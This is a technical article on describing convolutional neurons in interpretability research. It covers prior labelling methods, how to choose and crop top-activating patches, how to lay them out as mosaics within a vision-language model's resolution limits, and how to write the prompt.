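# Describing convolutional neurons from their top-activating image patches: low-level and object-level prompts for a vision-language model

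## Convolutional neurons and the idea of describing them in words

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for images, made of a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters across its input and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the numbers in the filters, so nobody decides in advance what any one filter will respond to. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, try to find this out after training by collecting the pieces of images that activate a filter most and describing in words what those pieces have in common. At first people did this by eye. More recently, researchers have used vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and produce text. One method is to join the pieces into a single grid, called a mosaic, and ask the VLM what they share.

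### What a neuron computes

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. A filter in the first layer is a small block of weights. At every position the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, adds up the products and a constant, and in most designs replaces a negative result with zero. Later layers do the same to the grids that the layer before them produced. The output of filter $k$ at position $p$ is

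$$a_k(p) = \max\Big(0,\; b_k + \sum_{c}\sum_{\delta} w_{k,c}(\delta)\, x_c(p+\delta)\Big)$$

where $x_c$ is the $c$-th input grid, $\delta$ runs over the cells of the filter, $w$ holds the weights and $b_k$ is the constant. A first-layer filter with positive weights on its left half and matching negative weights on its right half gives a large number where a light area meets a dark one to its right, and almost nothing on a plain wall.

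One such filter with its grid of outputs is a channel. Papers on labelling mostly call it a "neuron", a usage that *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) adopts from earlier work. The grid is the neuron's activation map, and each number in it is the neuron's activation at one position. In AlexNet, an early and much-studied network, the first convolutional layer has 96 neurons with 55 by 55 maps, and the fifth has 256 neurons with 13 by 13 maps. To rank whole images, researchers need one number per image, so they take the mean or maximum of the map and call this the activation too.

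The receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect a neuron's activation at one position. It grows with depth because each filter covers several outputs of the layer below. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) compared the theoretical size of receptive fields in AlexNet, which follows from the architecture, with the size they measured. They covered one small square after another in strongly activating images and recorded how much the activation changed. After the first layer, the theoretical size was 19 pixels across and the measured size was about 18. At the end of the convolutional layers, the theoretical size was 195 pixels, but the measured size averaged 72.

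A convolutional neuron is a single function from image patches to numbers, which the network applies across the image. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) likewise defines the neuron's input as a patch the size of its receptive field. This is also why it makes sense to describe neurons from patches rather than whole images, since a street scene may score highly only because of a hubcap in one corner.

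### Why a label is worth having

AlexNet's five convolutional layers contain 1,376 neurons, and later networks have many more. Short labels for these neurons let a researcher search them without looking through thousands of images, and can reveal things that the training data never named. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined a network trained to classify scenes. The 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, although the training labels named only places such as "airfield" and "hangar".

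Labels also help diagnose a network's errors. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked at photographs that ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, had wrongly classified as bees. Most of these images strongly activated groups of neurons whose top patches showed pink petals or green backgrounds. When the researchers switched off those neurons, the network no longer classified the images as bees, while switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

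A label summarises what activates a neuron, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that this doesn't establish whether the network uses the neuron for that concept. Removing the neuron tests this more directly. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) removed a neuron labelled "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and accuracy on the guacamole class fell by 84%. This shows that a label can reflect a neuron's role in the network, but because they picked the neuron as an illustration, it doesn't show how often labels do so.

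Giving each neuron one label assumes that it responds to one kind of thing, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated kinds. *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) cites a neuron in Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Single neurons are still better candidates for a label than arbitrary mixtures of neurons. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) applied a random rotation to the outputs of AlexNet's fifth layer, so that each new "neuron" was a weighted sum of the old ones. The rotation lost no information, but the number of distinct human concepts matched to the layer fell by 80%.

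Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to separate the meanings that a polysemantic neuron mixes. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer. It turns each activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ with few non-zero entries, and then has to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1(x-b_1)+b_2)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 z + b_3$$

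ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Other versions, such as the one in *SAE-V* (2025), penalise the sum of the entries instead. Each entry of $z$ corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, called an SAE feature, and researchers hope that each direction has a single meaning. Zhang and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 features on one layer of a VLM. Researchers label such features from their top-activating images much as they label neurons, so results carry over to some extent. But SAEs are designed to remove the mixtures that make a convolutional neuron hard to label, so a procedure that works on SAE features may do worse on raw channels.

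### Choosing from a list

People wrote the early labels. Zhou and colleagues paid online workers to look at the 60 image segments that most activated a neuron. The workers named the common theme in their own words, marked the segments that did not fit, and placed the theme on one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to objects and scenes. For around 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than 75% of the segments fit the theme (this share is the label's coverage). The labels were detailed, but labelling each new network required hiring workers again.

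Network Dissection automated the naming. Bau and colleagues merged several image collections into one, Broden, in which people had outlined concepts, mostly pixel by pixel. Its list has 584 objects, 234 object parts, 47 textures and 11 colours, as well as scenes and materials. For each neuron $k$ they enlarged the activation map to the size of the image's annotations and kept only the positions with the highest 0.5% of activations, which gives a mask $M_k(x)$ for every image $x$. They then compared this mask with the outline $L_c(x)$ of each concept $c$ by intersection over union:

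$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is 1 if the mask and the outline always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04, and it was labeled with its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low, but *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* notes that only a small fraction of neurons exceeded it, even in ResNet.

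The method's other weakness was its list of concepts. Bau and colleagues asked people whether each label described most of a neuron's top patches, counting only neurons that people could interpret. Raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in AlexNet's fifth layer but only 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels that people had written. Bau and colleagues attributed the poor first-layer result to Broden, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the neurons there. For one neuron in the fourth layer, a person wrote "horizontal lines" but the method returned "crosswalk", which can happen when a list lacks the right low-level phrase. *CoSy* (2024) notes another limitation, that the method gives each neuron only one concept.

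Extending Broden means outlining more concepts by hand. CLIP offered a way to avoid this. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. One part of CLIP turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a text into a vector. Training pushes the vectors of true pairs towards the same direction and those of mismatched pairs apart. The similarity of two vectors then measures how well a text fits an image, even if nobody prepared that text as a category. CLIP can only score texts that someone supplies, not write its own.

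CLIP-Dissect uses those scores in place of outlines. Oikarinen and Weng score every image in a probing set against every word in a list, and record the neuron's mean activation on each image. They then give the neuron the word whose scores best follow its activations. Their preferred rule favours words that fit the strongly activating images and discounts words that would fit almost any image. With the 20,000 most common English words as the list, the method labels five layers of ResNet-50 in about four minutes. It works from whole images and ignores where in the image the neuron was active.

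The effect of the word list can be measured in the network's final layer, where each neuron stands for a class and the right label is known. The semantic similarity between CLIP-Dissect's labels and the true class names was 0.42 with a list of 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 with the class names themselves. The class names are an easy list, since they include every right answer and few distractions, but the gap suggests that much of the error came from missing words. Zhao and colleagues moved partway towards open description by having a language model write the list. They asked it for the distinguishing features of each class, then used CLIP to match patches to the phrases. Any list can still omit the right phrase. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) had a language model propose new labels over repeated rounds, and they report that on average 25% of the concepts they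 found were missing from predefined vocabularies.

### Writing the description instead

MILAN, the method of *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, did away with the list by training a model to write. For some 20,000 neurons from seven networks, three people each described what 15 highly activating image regions had in common. From these 60,000 descriptions the researchers trained a captioning model, which estimates the probability $p(d \mid E)$ that a person would give description $d$ to a set of regions $E$, and a language model, which estimates the probability $p(d)$ that a person would use $d$ for any neuron at all. MILAN picks the description that maximises

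$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

The subtraction penalizes phrases that would suit any neuron. On AlexNet neurons that the captioner had not seen in training, MILAN's descriptions matched human descriptions more closely than Network Dissection's labels did (0.38 against 0.24 on a text-similarity score). MILAN also made errors that a method with a fixed list of labels could not. It mistook brass instruments for noodle dishes, fell back on phrases like "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. Its description of a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes omitted the cupcakes.

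Large pretrained models made the special training set unnecessary. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) presents Describe-and-Dissect, which uses BLIP, a captioning model, to caption each top-activating image or crop separately. GPT-3.5 Turbo is given only the captions and generates five candidate descriptions of what most of them share. An image generator then produces ten images for each candidate, and the method selects a candidate mainly by how strongly its images activate the neuron. Human raters preferred its descriptions to those from the earlier methods.

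GPT-3.5 compares the images only through their captions, so it can't use any visual detail that BLIP leaves out. Six captions about dogs on lawns will yield "dogs on grass" even if the neuron responds to a diagonal edge that all six pictures contain. The MILAN researchers had already noticed that descriptions missed low-level visual similarities in earlier work that used an off-the-shelf captioner to describe clusters of images. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still relies on captions, using a language model to explain SAE features from captions of patches and their activation scores. One caption calls a patch of grass "lush and vibrant", which is unlikely to help identify a texture.

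### Showing all the patches at once

The obvious fix is to show one model the images side by side. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, shrank a neuron's top-activating images without cropping them, arranged them in a grid and asked GPT-4V, a VLM, what concept they had in common. Zhang and colleagues gave a VLM the top five images for an SAE feature, with the inactive regions blacked out. Cao and colleagues come closest to the mosaic of patches, since they had GPT-4o describe crops that activate groups of neurons in convolutional networks. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the idea to biology, using Gemini 3.0 Pro to describe the images that a computer model predicts will most and least activate neurons in the visual cortex of macaques.

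One improvement is that the vocabulary is open, so the method can use a description like "horizontal lines" even if no dataset has a class for it. Another is that the VLM compares the patches as images, so it can identify a shared curve or colour boundary that no single caption would mention. The method also doesn't require training a captioner, and Hoang and colleagues expect it to improve as VLMs do.

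The method loses the check that a fixed list of concepts provides, because the VLM describes each neuron in its own words. Network Dissection scores each label by its overlap with outlines that people drew, and CLIP-Dissect chooses the label that scores highest among thousands of words on the same images. A VLM's description has no such score or comparison behind it. Hoang and colleagues say that a neuron captures a concept if images that contain the concept tend to activate it more than images that do not. Measuring this requires some way to decide which images contain the concept. Broden's annotators recorded this for every concept on their list, but a phrase that a VLM has made up has no such record, so someone has to find or generate test images afterward.

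Freer wording does not guarantee a better label either. Zaigrajew and colleagues ran several methods on the *CoSy* benchmark, which tests whether images generated from a label activate the neuron more than comparison images do (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). For neurons in the final pooled layer of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.90 with its fixed vocabulary, and Describe-and-Dissect scored 0.77 with its free text. The scores were closer on ResNet-50, at 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.85 for Describe-and-Dissect.

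## Choosing the patches and building the mosaic

The VLM receives only a grid of pictures, not the network or its activations, so its label depends on which pictures the researcher picks and how much of each one remains after cropping and shrinking. The researcher first records the neuron's activation maps on a set of images called the probing set. They reduce each map to one number, rank the images by it, and crop the part of each top image that the neuron responded to. After removing near-duplicates, they arrange the remaining patches in a grid.

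### Ranking the images

A label can only reflect what the probing set contains. If a neuron responds to snow and the set has no snow, the top patches may show white walls and bed sheets. A broad collection lowers this risk. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, searched the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cao and colleagues took one class at a time and used only the images that the network had assigned to it, which suited their aim of tracing how the network recognises a given class, such as bees. The top patches then show what activates a neuron most among images classified as bees, and the same neuron could have quite different top patches among images classified as trucks. A broad set is therefore better for labelling the neuron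 as a whole.

A single pass of an image through the network produces the maps of every neuron, so recording a whole layer takes hardly longer than recording one neuron. But the maps hold a lot of data. In VGG-16, the seventh of the thirteen convolutional layers, conv3_3, has 56 by 56 maps, so 50,000 images give about 157 million activations per neuron. For ranking and cropping, it is enough to keep the highest value in each map, its position and perhaps the average.

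The two common ways of reducing a map to one number are the maximum and the spatial average:

$$s_{\max}(x) = \max_p a_k(p), \qquad s_{\text{avg}}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p a_k(p)$$

where $N$ is the number of positions in the map. Suppose one image gives an activation of 50 at a single position of a 56 by 56 map and zero elsewhere, while another gives 5 everywhere. The maxima are 50 and 5, but the averages are 0.016 and 5, so the two rules rank the images in opposite orders. Ranking by the maximum brings up images with one strong response, however small the region, such as a bird's eye in a landscape. Ranking by the average brings up images in which the feature fills the frame, such as gravel or brickwork, and can bury a small object.

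Borowski and colleagues ranked images by the average activation in the map, which makes sense because they showed people whole images. They averaged before the step that replaces negative values with zero, so strongly negative positions lowered an image's rank. Zhao and colleagues used the largest activation in the map. The maximum is the more natural choice for a mosaic of patches, because it ranks each image by the activation of the patch that the VLM will receive. However, one outlying position is enough to put an image at the top.

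### Cropping to the receptive field

The receptive field at the peak of the map is a safe crop in one sense, since no pixel outside it can have affected the activation there. Its size follows from the architecture. Let $r$ be the width of the receptive field in pixels, and let $j$ be the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions of the map. Both start at 1. A layer with filter width $f$ and stride $s$ (the number of cells that the filter moves at a time) changes them to

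$$r_{\text{new}} = r + (f-1)\,j, \qquad j_{\text{new}} = s\,j$$

The convolutions in VGG-16 have $f=3$ and $s=1$, so each adds $2j$ to the width. They come in five blocks, each ending with a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in every 2 by 2 square. Pooling has $f=2$ and $s=2$, so it adds $j$ to the width and then doubles $j$.

| Block | $j$ within the block | Width after each convolution | Width after pooling |
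| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3, 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 10, 14 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 24, 32, 40 | 44 |
| 4 | 8 | 60, 76, 92 | 100 |
| 5 | 16 | 132, 164, 196 | 212 |

A neuron in the first layer, conv1_1, responds to a region of 3 by 3 pixels, one in conv3_3 to 40 by 40, and one in the last convolutional layer, conv5_3, to 196 by 196.

The researcher also has to know where the crop lies. With VGG-16's padding (a border of zeros added around each grid), position $i$ of a conv3_3 map corresponds to pixels $4i-18$ to $4i+21$, counting from zero. If the peak is at row 20 and column 30, the crop runs from row 62 to row 101 and from column 102 to column 141. For conv5_3 the range is $16i-90$ to $16i+105$. In a 224-pixel image, only the four central positions of the 14 by 14 map have receptive fields wholly inside the image. Elsewhere the software has to cut the crop short or fill the missing part with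 a plain colour, which adds a border that was not in the photograph.

In the earliest layers, the patches are so small that the researcher must enlarge them. A 192-pixel tile shows a conv1_1 patch at 64 times its width. Enlarging adds no detail, but it does add artefacts that depend on the method. If the software repeats pixels, the tile becomes nine flat squares with hard horizontal and vertical borders, and the VLM may well label it "pixelated blocks". If the software interpolates smoothly, a sharp edge between adjacent pixels becomes a ramp about 64 pixels wide, which the VLM is likely to label "soft gradient" or "blur". Every tile in the mosaic has the same artefact, so a VLM asked what the tiles have in common may describe the artefact. At conv3_3 the enlargement is only about fivefold, and at conv5_3 there is none.

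One remedy is to crop a wider window, perhaps 24 pixels across, and outline the 3 by 3 square at its centre. The VLM then receives a recognisable piece of the photograph, enlarged to eight times its size. But the wider window may also show part of an object, so the VLM could label a neuron that responds to a dark-to-light edge as "window frame".

Deep layers have the opposite problem, because their theoretical receptive fields are too large. After AlexNet's final pooling layer, a crop the size of the theoretical receptive field would show about seven times the area that mattered, based on the receptive fields Zhou and colleagues measured. For the last layer of ResNet-50, the recursion gives a receptive field more than 400 pixels wide. This is larger than the network's usual input, so cropping to it leaves the whole image.

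### Smaller crops

A simple way to get a tighter crop is to centre a fixed window on the peak and choose its width from measurements like those of Zhou and colleagues. The researcher can check the width by greying out everything outside the window and running the image through the network again. The activation at the peak cannot change if the window is as large as the receptive field, but when the window is smaller, the fall in activation shows how much the crop has left out.

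A centred window assumes that the neuron responded to the middle of its receptive field. This can be wrong, for example if the neuron responds to whatever lies beneath an overhanging edge. Covering parts of the image can find the region that caused the response without this assumption. Zhao and colleagues take the images with the highest activations, move an occluder across each in steps of 3 pixels, and record how much the activation changes from its original value. They average the occluded regions, weighted by these changes, to map the pixels that affected the activation, then turn the map into a mask and apply it to the image.

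This takes a lot of computing. An occluder 11 pixels wide has 72 positions along each side of a 224-pixel image, which makes 5,184 occluded copies of one image and about 83,000 for a mosaic of sixteen. The process must be repeated for every neuron because each has its own top images. Zhao and colleagues also use the size of the change in activation and ignore its sign, so the mask can include regions that suppress the neuron, since hiding them raises its activation. Keeping only the decreases in activation would avoid this.

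Cao and colleagues cut each image into crops in advance and run every crop through the network as a separate image, rather than searching for the region. The crops are 100%, 50% and 25% of the image's width and height, and neighbouring crops of the same size overlap by 50%. This gives 1 crop at full size, 9 at half size and 49 at quarter size, or 59 per image. Their total of roughly 2,500 patches per class would come from about 42 images. The 50 patches with the highest activation represent the neuron, and these tend to be small crops in early layers and large ones in later layers.

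The method can be used without knowing the architecture, and the overlap guarantees that anything up to half a window across lies wholly inside some window. But it also changes the network's input. If the software enlarges a quarter-size crop to the network's usual 224 pixels, everything in it becomes four times as large. Fine netting then has the spacing of a garden fence, so the crop may rank highly for a neuron that responds to fences, even though that neuron never responds to netting at its ordinary size. A crop located using the activation map of the original image doesn't have this problem.

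Neither Cao and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues compare their crops with another kind, so the choice has to be based on the geometry of the receptive field. In early layers, the receptive field is already a tight crop. In deep layers, a window around the activation peak takes little compute, and occlusion is worth the extra compute for the few neurons whose patches make no sense when centred on the peak.

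### Near-duplicates and mixed patches

The sixteen tiles are separate pieces of evidence only if they come from different scenes. If six of them come from a burst of photographs of the same dog, "dog" fits at least six tiles whatever the neuron responds to. Sliding windows add more repetition because neighbouring crops share half their area and every small crop lies inside larger ones. Limiting the selection to one patch per image removes most of the repetition. To avoid repeating a scene that appears in several photographs, the researcher can compare the source images, for instance by the similarity of their CLIP vectors, and keep only the higher-ranked of any very similar pair.

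The comparison should use the source images, not the patches. If a neuron responds to vertical edges, its top forty-pixel patches will look alike, and a filter that removes similar patches would discard the pattern the VLM is supposed to find.

The top patches of a polysemantic neuron have the opposite problem, because they may have nothing in common. Cao and colleagues split them into groups. They represent each patch by the average activation of every neuron in the preceding layer, then repeatedly merge the patches or groups whose representations are closest. They choose the number of groups by the silhouette score, which compares each patch's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group. A researcher could then build one mosaic per group, keeping a neuron's cat faces apart from its car fronts, and get a label for each. But the search for the number of groups starts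 at two, so it also splits the patches of neurons that respond to only one kind of thing. If both mosaics get the same label, there was probably only one group.

### How many patches, and how extreme

The procedure assumes that a few strongly activating images reveal what a neuron responds to. Borowski and colleagues tested this with people, on channels of the convolutional network Inception v1. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new images would activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were natural photographs, 82% when they were synthetic images optimised to activate the channel as much as possible, and close to chance (50%) without examples.

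This result was surprising because Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs only as a baseline. The photographs' advantage is a good reason to fill the mosaic with real patches. It held across most layers, and for both randomly drawn channels and those picked because they looked interpretable. The first experiment had only ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, but a second with 23 people found no significant difference between experts and lay people.

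The second experiment also varied the number of examples. Participants were 73% accurate when they saw a single strongly activating photograph. Accuracy tended to rise when they saw nine examples instead of one, and when the researchers added the least activating images. It reached 91% with nine of each.

These figures are close to a best case, because Borowski and colleagues took both new images from the extremes of the channel's activations, where strong and weak responses are easier to tell apart than in the middle of the range. Participants also didn't have to put the feature into words to pick the right image. The researchers write that they were often surprised by correct answers and could not explain them. The channels that participants found hard tended to have varied examples, or examples that shared several plausible features, and a VLM would have to choose among the same candidates.

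In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) varied the number, choice and layout of the examples given to VLMs. Their three datasets were computer-generated faces, microscope images of head and neck tumours, and satellite images of Europe. GPT-4.1 wrote labels for all three, and Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model with public weights, wrote labels for the faces only. For the results in the table below, every query also contained images that did not activate the feature. To score a label, GPT-4.1 used it to sort new images by whether they activate the feature. The table gives the average score in per cent, and guessing would score about 50.

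| Setting | Faces, GPT-4.1 | Faces, Qwen3-VL | Tissue, GPT-4.1 | Satellite, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 sample | 48.2 | 48.2 | 64.3 | 63.4 |
| 4 samples | 57.0 | 53.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| 8 samples | 59.3 | 57.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 |
| 16 samples | 59.7 | 59.5 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| 24 samples | 60.9 | 59.9 | 68.1 | 69.7 |
| Two grids | 59.9 | 59.0 | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| One grid | 57.3 | 54.3 | 66.2 | 69.4 |
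| Pairs | 56.9 | 50.1 | 65.8 | 70.4 |
| Separate images | 56.1 | 50.5 | 69.6 | 71.1 |
| Random, above 10th percentile | 59.3 | 58.6 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Random, above 50th percentile | 62.0 | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Random, above 90th percentile | 64.9 | 66.4 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| Most extreme samples | 64.1 | 64.6 | 63.6 | 65.0 |

The features in this experiment were SAE features rather than convolutional neurons. Meissen and colleagues trained the SAEs on the single vector in which a vision model summarises a whole image. This left no position to crop to, so the VLMs received whole images.

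More samples helped everywhere, but most of the gain came early. Going from one sample to eight raised the tissue score by 3.6 points. Going from eight to 24 added only 0.2, well below the 0.9 points the researchers give as the smallest difference they can detect on that dataset. A mosaic of sixteen is therefore already in the range where more samples add little.

The best activation range depended on the dataset. The percentiles cover only images on which the feature was active, so "above the 90th percentile" means a random draw from the most active tenth of those images. For faces, labels improved with stronger activation over nearly the whole range. For tissue and satellite images, the best ranges began at the 40th and 50th percentiles, and labels from the very strongest samples scored about six points lower than labels from the best range. On both of these datasets, even a random draw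 from the top tenth did better than the very strongest samples.

Meissen and colleagues explain this with outliers. One tissue feature seemed to respond to hypochromasia, meaning tissue that has taken up little stain. The images that activate such a feature most may be slides with no tissue on them. The high activation is correct, since empty slides are extremely pale, but a VLM cannot infer "weakly stained tissue" from a grid of them. The strongest samples also resemble one another, which gives the VLM less variation for identifying what is essential. The generated faces contain few such outliers, which would explain why extreme samples did comparatively little harm there. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by removing the empty slides and labelling the feature again.

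Broader samples also do better partly because of how labels are scored. The new images include weakly activating ones, so a label that fits only the strongest examples loses points on the rest. This would matter less to someone who only wants to know what activates a feature most strongly.

Hoang and colleagues take the highest-activating images and keep those most similar to each other. In the same comparison, this rule scored 63.5 on tissue and 64.5 on satellite images, about as low as the extreme samples. The rule deliberately reduces variety, so the low scores fit the explanation. However, Hoang and colleagues' method used no inactive images, and Meissen and colleagues added them.

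Convolutional neurons probably have outliers too. A first-layer filter that responds to edges gives a larger output when the contrast is higher, so its top patches will be the highest-contrast edges in the probing set, which may well come from printed text, barcodes and the borders of graphics. Sixteen such patches could lead the vision-language model to label the neuron "black lettering on white". A random draw from a wider range of activations would also include the edges of roofs and leaves, which share only the property that the filter computes.

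The percentiles do not carry over from SAE features to convolutional neurons, because an SAE feature is inactive on most images, while a convolutional neuron has a positive activation somewhere in almost every image. The SAEs for faces and satellite images had 512 features, of which about 20 were active on an average image. A typical feature was therefore active on about 4% of images, and the upper half of those is the top 2% of the whole set. For a neuron and 50,000 images, the equivalent would be to draw the sixteen patches at random from the top thousand. Borowski and colleagues stayed within the top 110. Both ranges are defensible, and it takes little work to build a mosaic from each and check whether the label depends on the choice.

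### Layout and the pixel budget

VLMs shrink large images before processing them, so a mosaic with more tiles may show less of each. According to the documentation that Meissen and colleagues consulted in November 2025, GPT-4.1 in its high-detail mode shrinks an image until its longer side is at most 2,048 pixels and its shorter side at most 768. A mosaic of 4 by 4 tiles, each 224 pixels wide, measures 896 by 896. Shrinking it to 768 leaves

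$$\frac{768}{4} = 192$$

pixels per tile, about 27% fewer pixels in area. An 8 by 8 mosaic would leave 96 pixels per tile.

Choosing the right shape for the mosaic can avoid the loss. Sixteen 224-pixel tiles in two rows of eight measure 1,792 by 448 pixels, which is within both limits, so GPT-4.1 receives them at full size. Meissen and colleagues allowed at most three rows of eight 256-pixel images per grid, or 2,048 by 768 pixels. GPT-4.1 also divides an image into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and accepts at most 1,536 of them, which is exactly the number in a grid of that size.

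The effect of shrinking depends on the layer. A 40-pixel patch from conv3_3 loses no detail in a 192-pixel tile. A 196-pixel patch from conv5_3 loses almost none at 192 pixels but loses half its resolution at 96. Whole images lose the most detail, since the relevant part may occupy only a small area of the tile.

GPT-4.1 is no longer a recent model, and limits differ between VLMs, so the researcher should look up the limits of the model in use and redo the calculation. A test mosaic with small numerals in each tile gives a rough check. If the VLM misreads the numerals, it is unlikely to recognize a fine texture at the same scale.

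The patches can also be sent as separate images, since GPT-4.1 accepts up to 500 in one request. Meissen and colleagues compared four layouts: one grid for active images and another for inactive ones, a single grid with the active images in the top row, active and inactive images joined in pairs, and every image on its own. For faces, two grids worked best with both VLMs. Layout affected Qwen3-VL more, with its score falling from 59.0 with two grids to about 50 with pairs or separate images. For tissue and satellite images, separate images worked best, scoring about 1.7 points higher than two grids.

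Meissen and colleagues attribute the difference to alignment. The faces are all in the same position in the frame, so glasses appear at the same height in every tile, whereas a river can cross a satellite image anywhere. If they are right, patches centred on the activation peak should suit a grid, because centring puts the feature in the middle of every tile. But resolution may also have affected the comparison. A single row of more than eight 256-pixel images exceeds 2,048 pixels, so a long row in the one-grid layout would have reached GPT-4.1 at a reduced size.

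A narrow mid-grey gap should separate the tiles. If a dark patch touches a light one, their boundary forms a straight edge that is in neither patch, and the VLM may treat it as evidence in a mosaic for an edge-detecting neuron. The gap prevents most of this. If the tiles are numbered in the gaps, outside the patches, the VLM can list which tiles a label fits, and the researcher can then check the label's coverage by eye.

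### Masks and heat maps

Large crops from deep layers often contain several things, and the researcher may want to show which of them activated the neuron. The researcher can mask the inactive parts, as Zhang and colleagues did for their SAE features by blacking them out. A heat map instead keeps the whole picture visible and tints it by activation, usually from blue for low to red for high.

Software usually makes a mask by enlarging the activation map to the size of the image and applying a threshold. In conv5_3, each of the 14 by 14 cells covers a square 16 pixels wide, but its activation may depend on an area up to 196 pixels wide. A tight mask can therefore hide part of what the neuron responded to. A black mask also adds shapes that weren't in the image, because every tile has a bright region with a hard outline on a dark background. Blurring or dimming the hidden parts instead makes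 the outline less noticeable.

In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) compared heat maps with coloured contours around the active regions. They showed GPT-5.6-Terra photographs of birds that strongly activated a feature, marked in one of these two ways, and asked which of two new photographs would activate the feature more. The model chose correctly for 70.6% of 1,000 pairs with heat maps and 67.0% with contours. The researchers suggest that the heat map separates strong from weak regions more clearly, especially when much of the image is active.

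However, the evidence for heat maps is limited. The comparison covered 200 SAE features from a vision transformer, not a convolutional network. In another comparison in the same paper, also with 200 features and the same bird photographs, the strongly activating examples gave only 63.4%. Scores evidently vary between sets of features by more than the heat map's lead. GPT-5.6-Terra also answered directly from the pictures, so the experiment did not measure whether heat maps improve written labels.

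A heat map's tint changes the colours in the patch, which is a problem when the VLM has to describe a neuron that responds to colour. Gu and colleagues supplied the untinted photograph next to each heat map and explained in the prompt that redder regions have higher activation. Doing the same in a mosaic doubles the number of tiles. Sixteen patches with their heat maps fill four rows of eight, and under GPT-4.1's limits each tile is again 192 pixels. In early layers the heat map is hardly worth the space, since the crop is already as small as the region the heat map would mark.

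Masks and heat maps show only where the neuron responded. Gu and colleagues point out that two features can be active in the same places but represent different properties, such as the colour and texture of the same plumage, and neither kind of marking can tell them apart.

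## Writing the prompt

The researcher sends the mosaic to the VLM with written instructions. Four published prompts illustrate the main choices. Cao and colleagues wrote theirs for crops that activate convolutional neurons. Meissen and colleagues wrote a short one for sets of images that activate the same SAE feature. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to label SAE features of SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) used MAIA, a system in which a VLM runs experiments on an SAE feature before naming it.

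| | Cao and colleagues | Meissen and colleagues | Surkov and colleagues | Stammer and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Image captioner | AI researcher | Interpretability researcher | Interpretability agent |
| Images described as | Similar images | Images with a common pattern | Images that trigger an SAE feature | Top images for a neuron or concept |
| What to find | A few common features | One common concept | What most images share | One concept, or several joined by "OR" |
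| Outliers | The model may ignore them | No rule | The model should expect some | They bear on a confidence score |
| Length | One or two sentences | "Short" | At most 15 words | "Concise and complete" |
| Before the label | List of features | Rationale | Up to 400 words of reasoning | Longer description |
| Option to find nothing | No | No | No | No |

None of the four papers appears to test a prompt clause by removing it and relabelling the same neurons. The argument for each clause therefore depends on the error it should prevent and on the published labels from prompts that include or omit it.

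Prompt wording can affect even comparisons that seem unrelated to it. When Meissen and colleagues compared image layouts, they also changed the prompt. For images sent separately, they asked for the concept "present on the left and missing on the right", although nothing was on the left or right. This layout still scored best on tissue and satellite images, but its score reflects both the layout and the wording.

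### The role and the description of the images

Assigning the model a role presumably sets the style of its answer. Cao and colleagues tell GPT-4o to act as an "Image Captioning Language Model", which suits a request for a caption. This role could also encourage the model to describe scenes and objects, which captions usually describe. The researcher roles in the other prompts may encourage it to look for a pattern across images. It is unknown whether any of these roles improves the labels.

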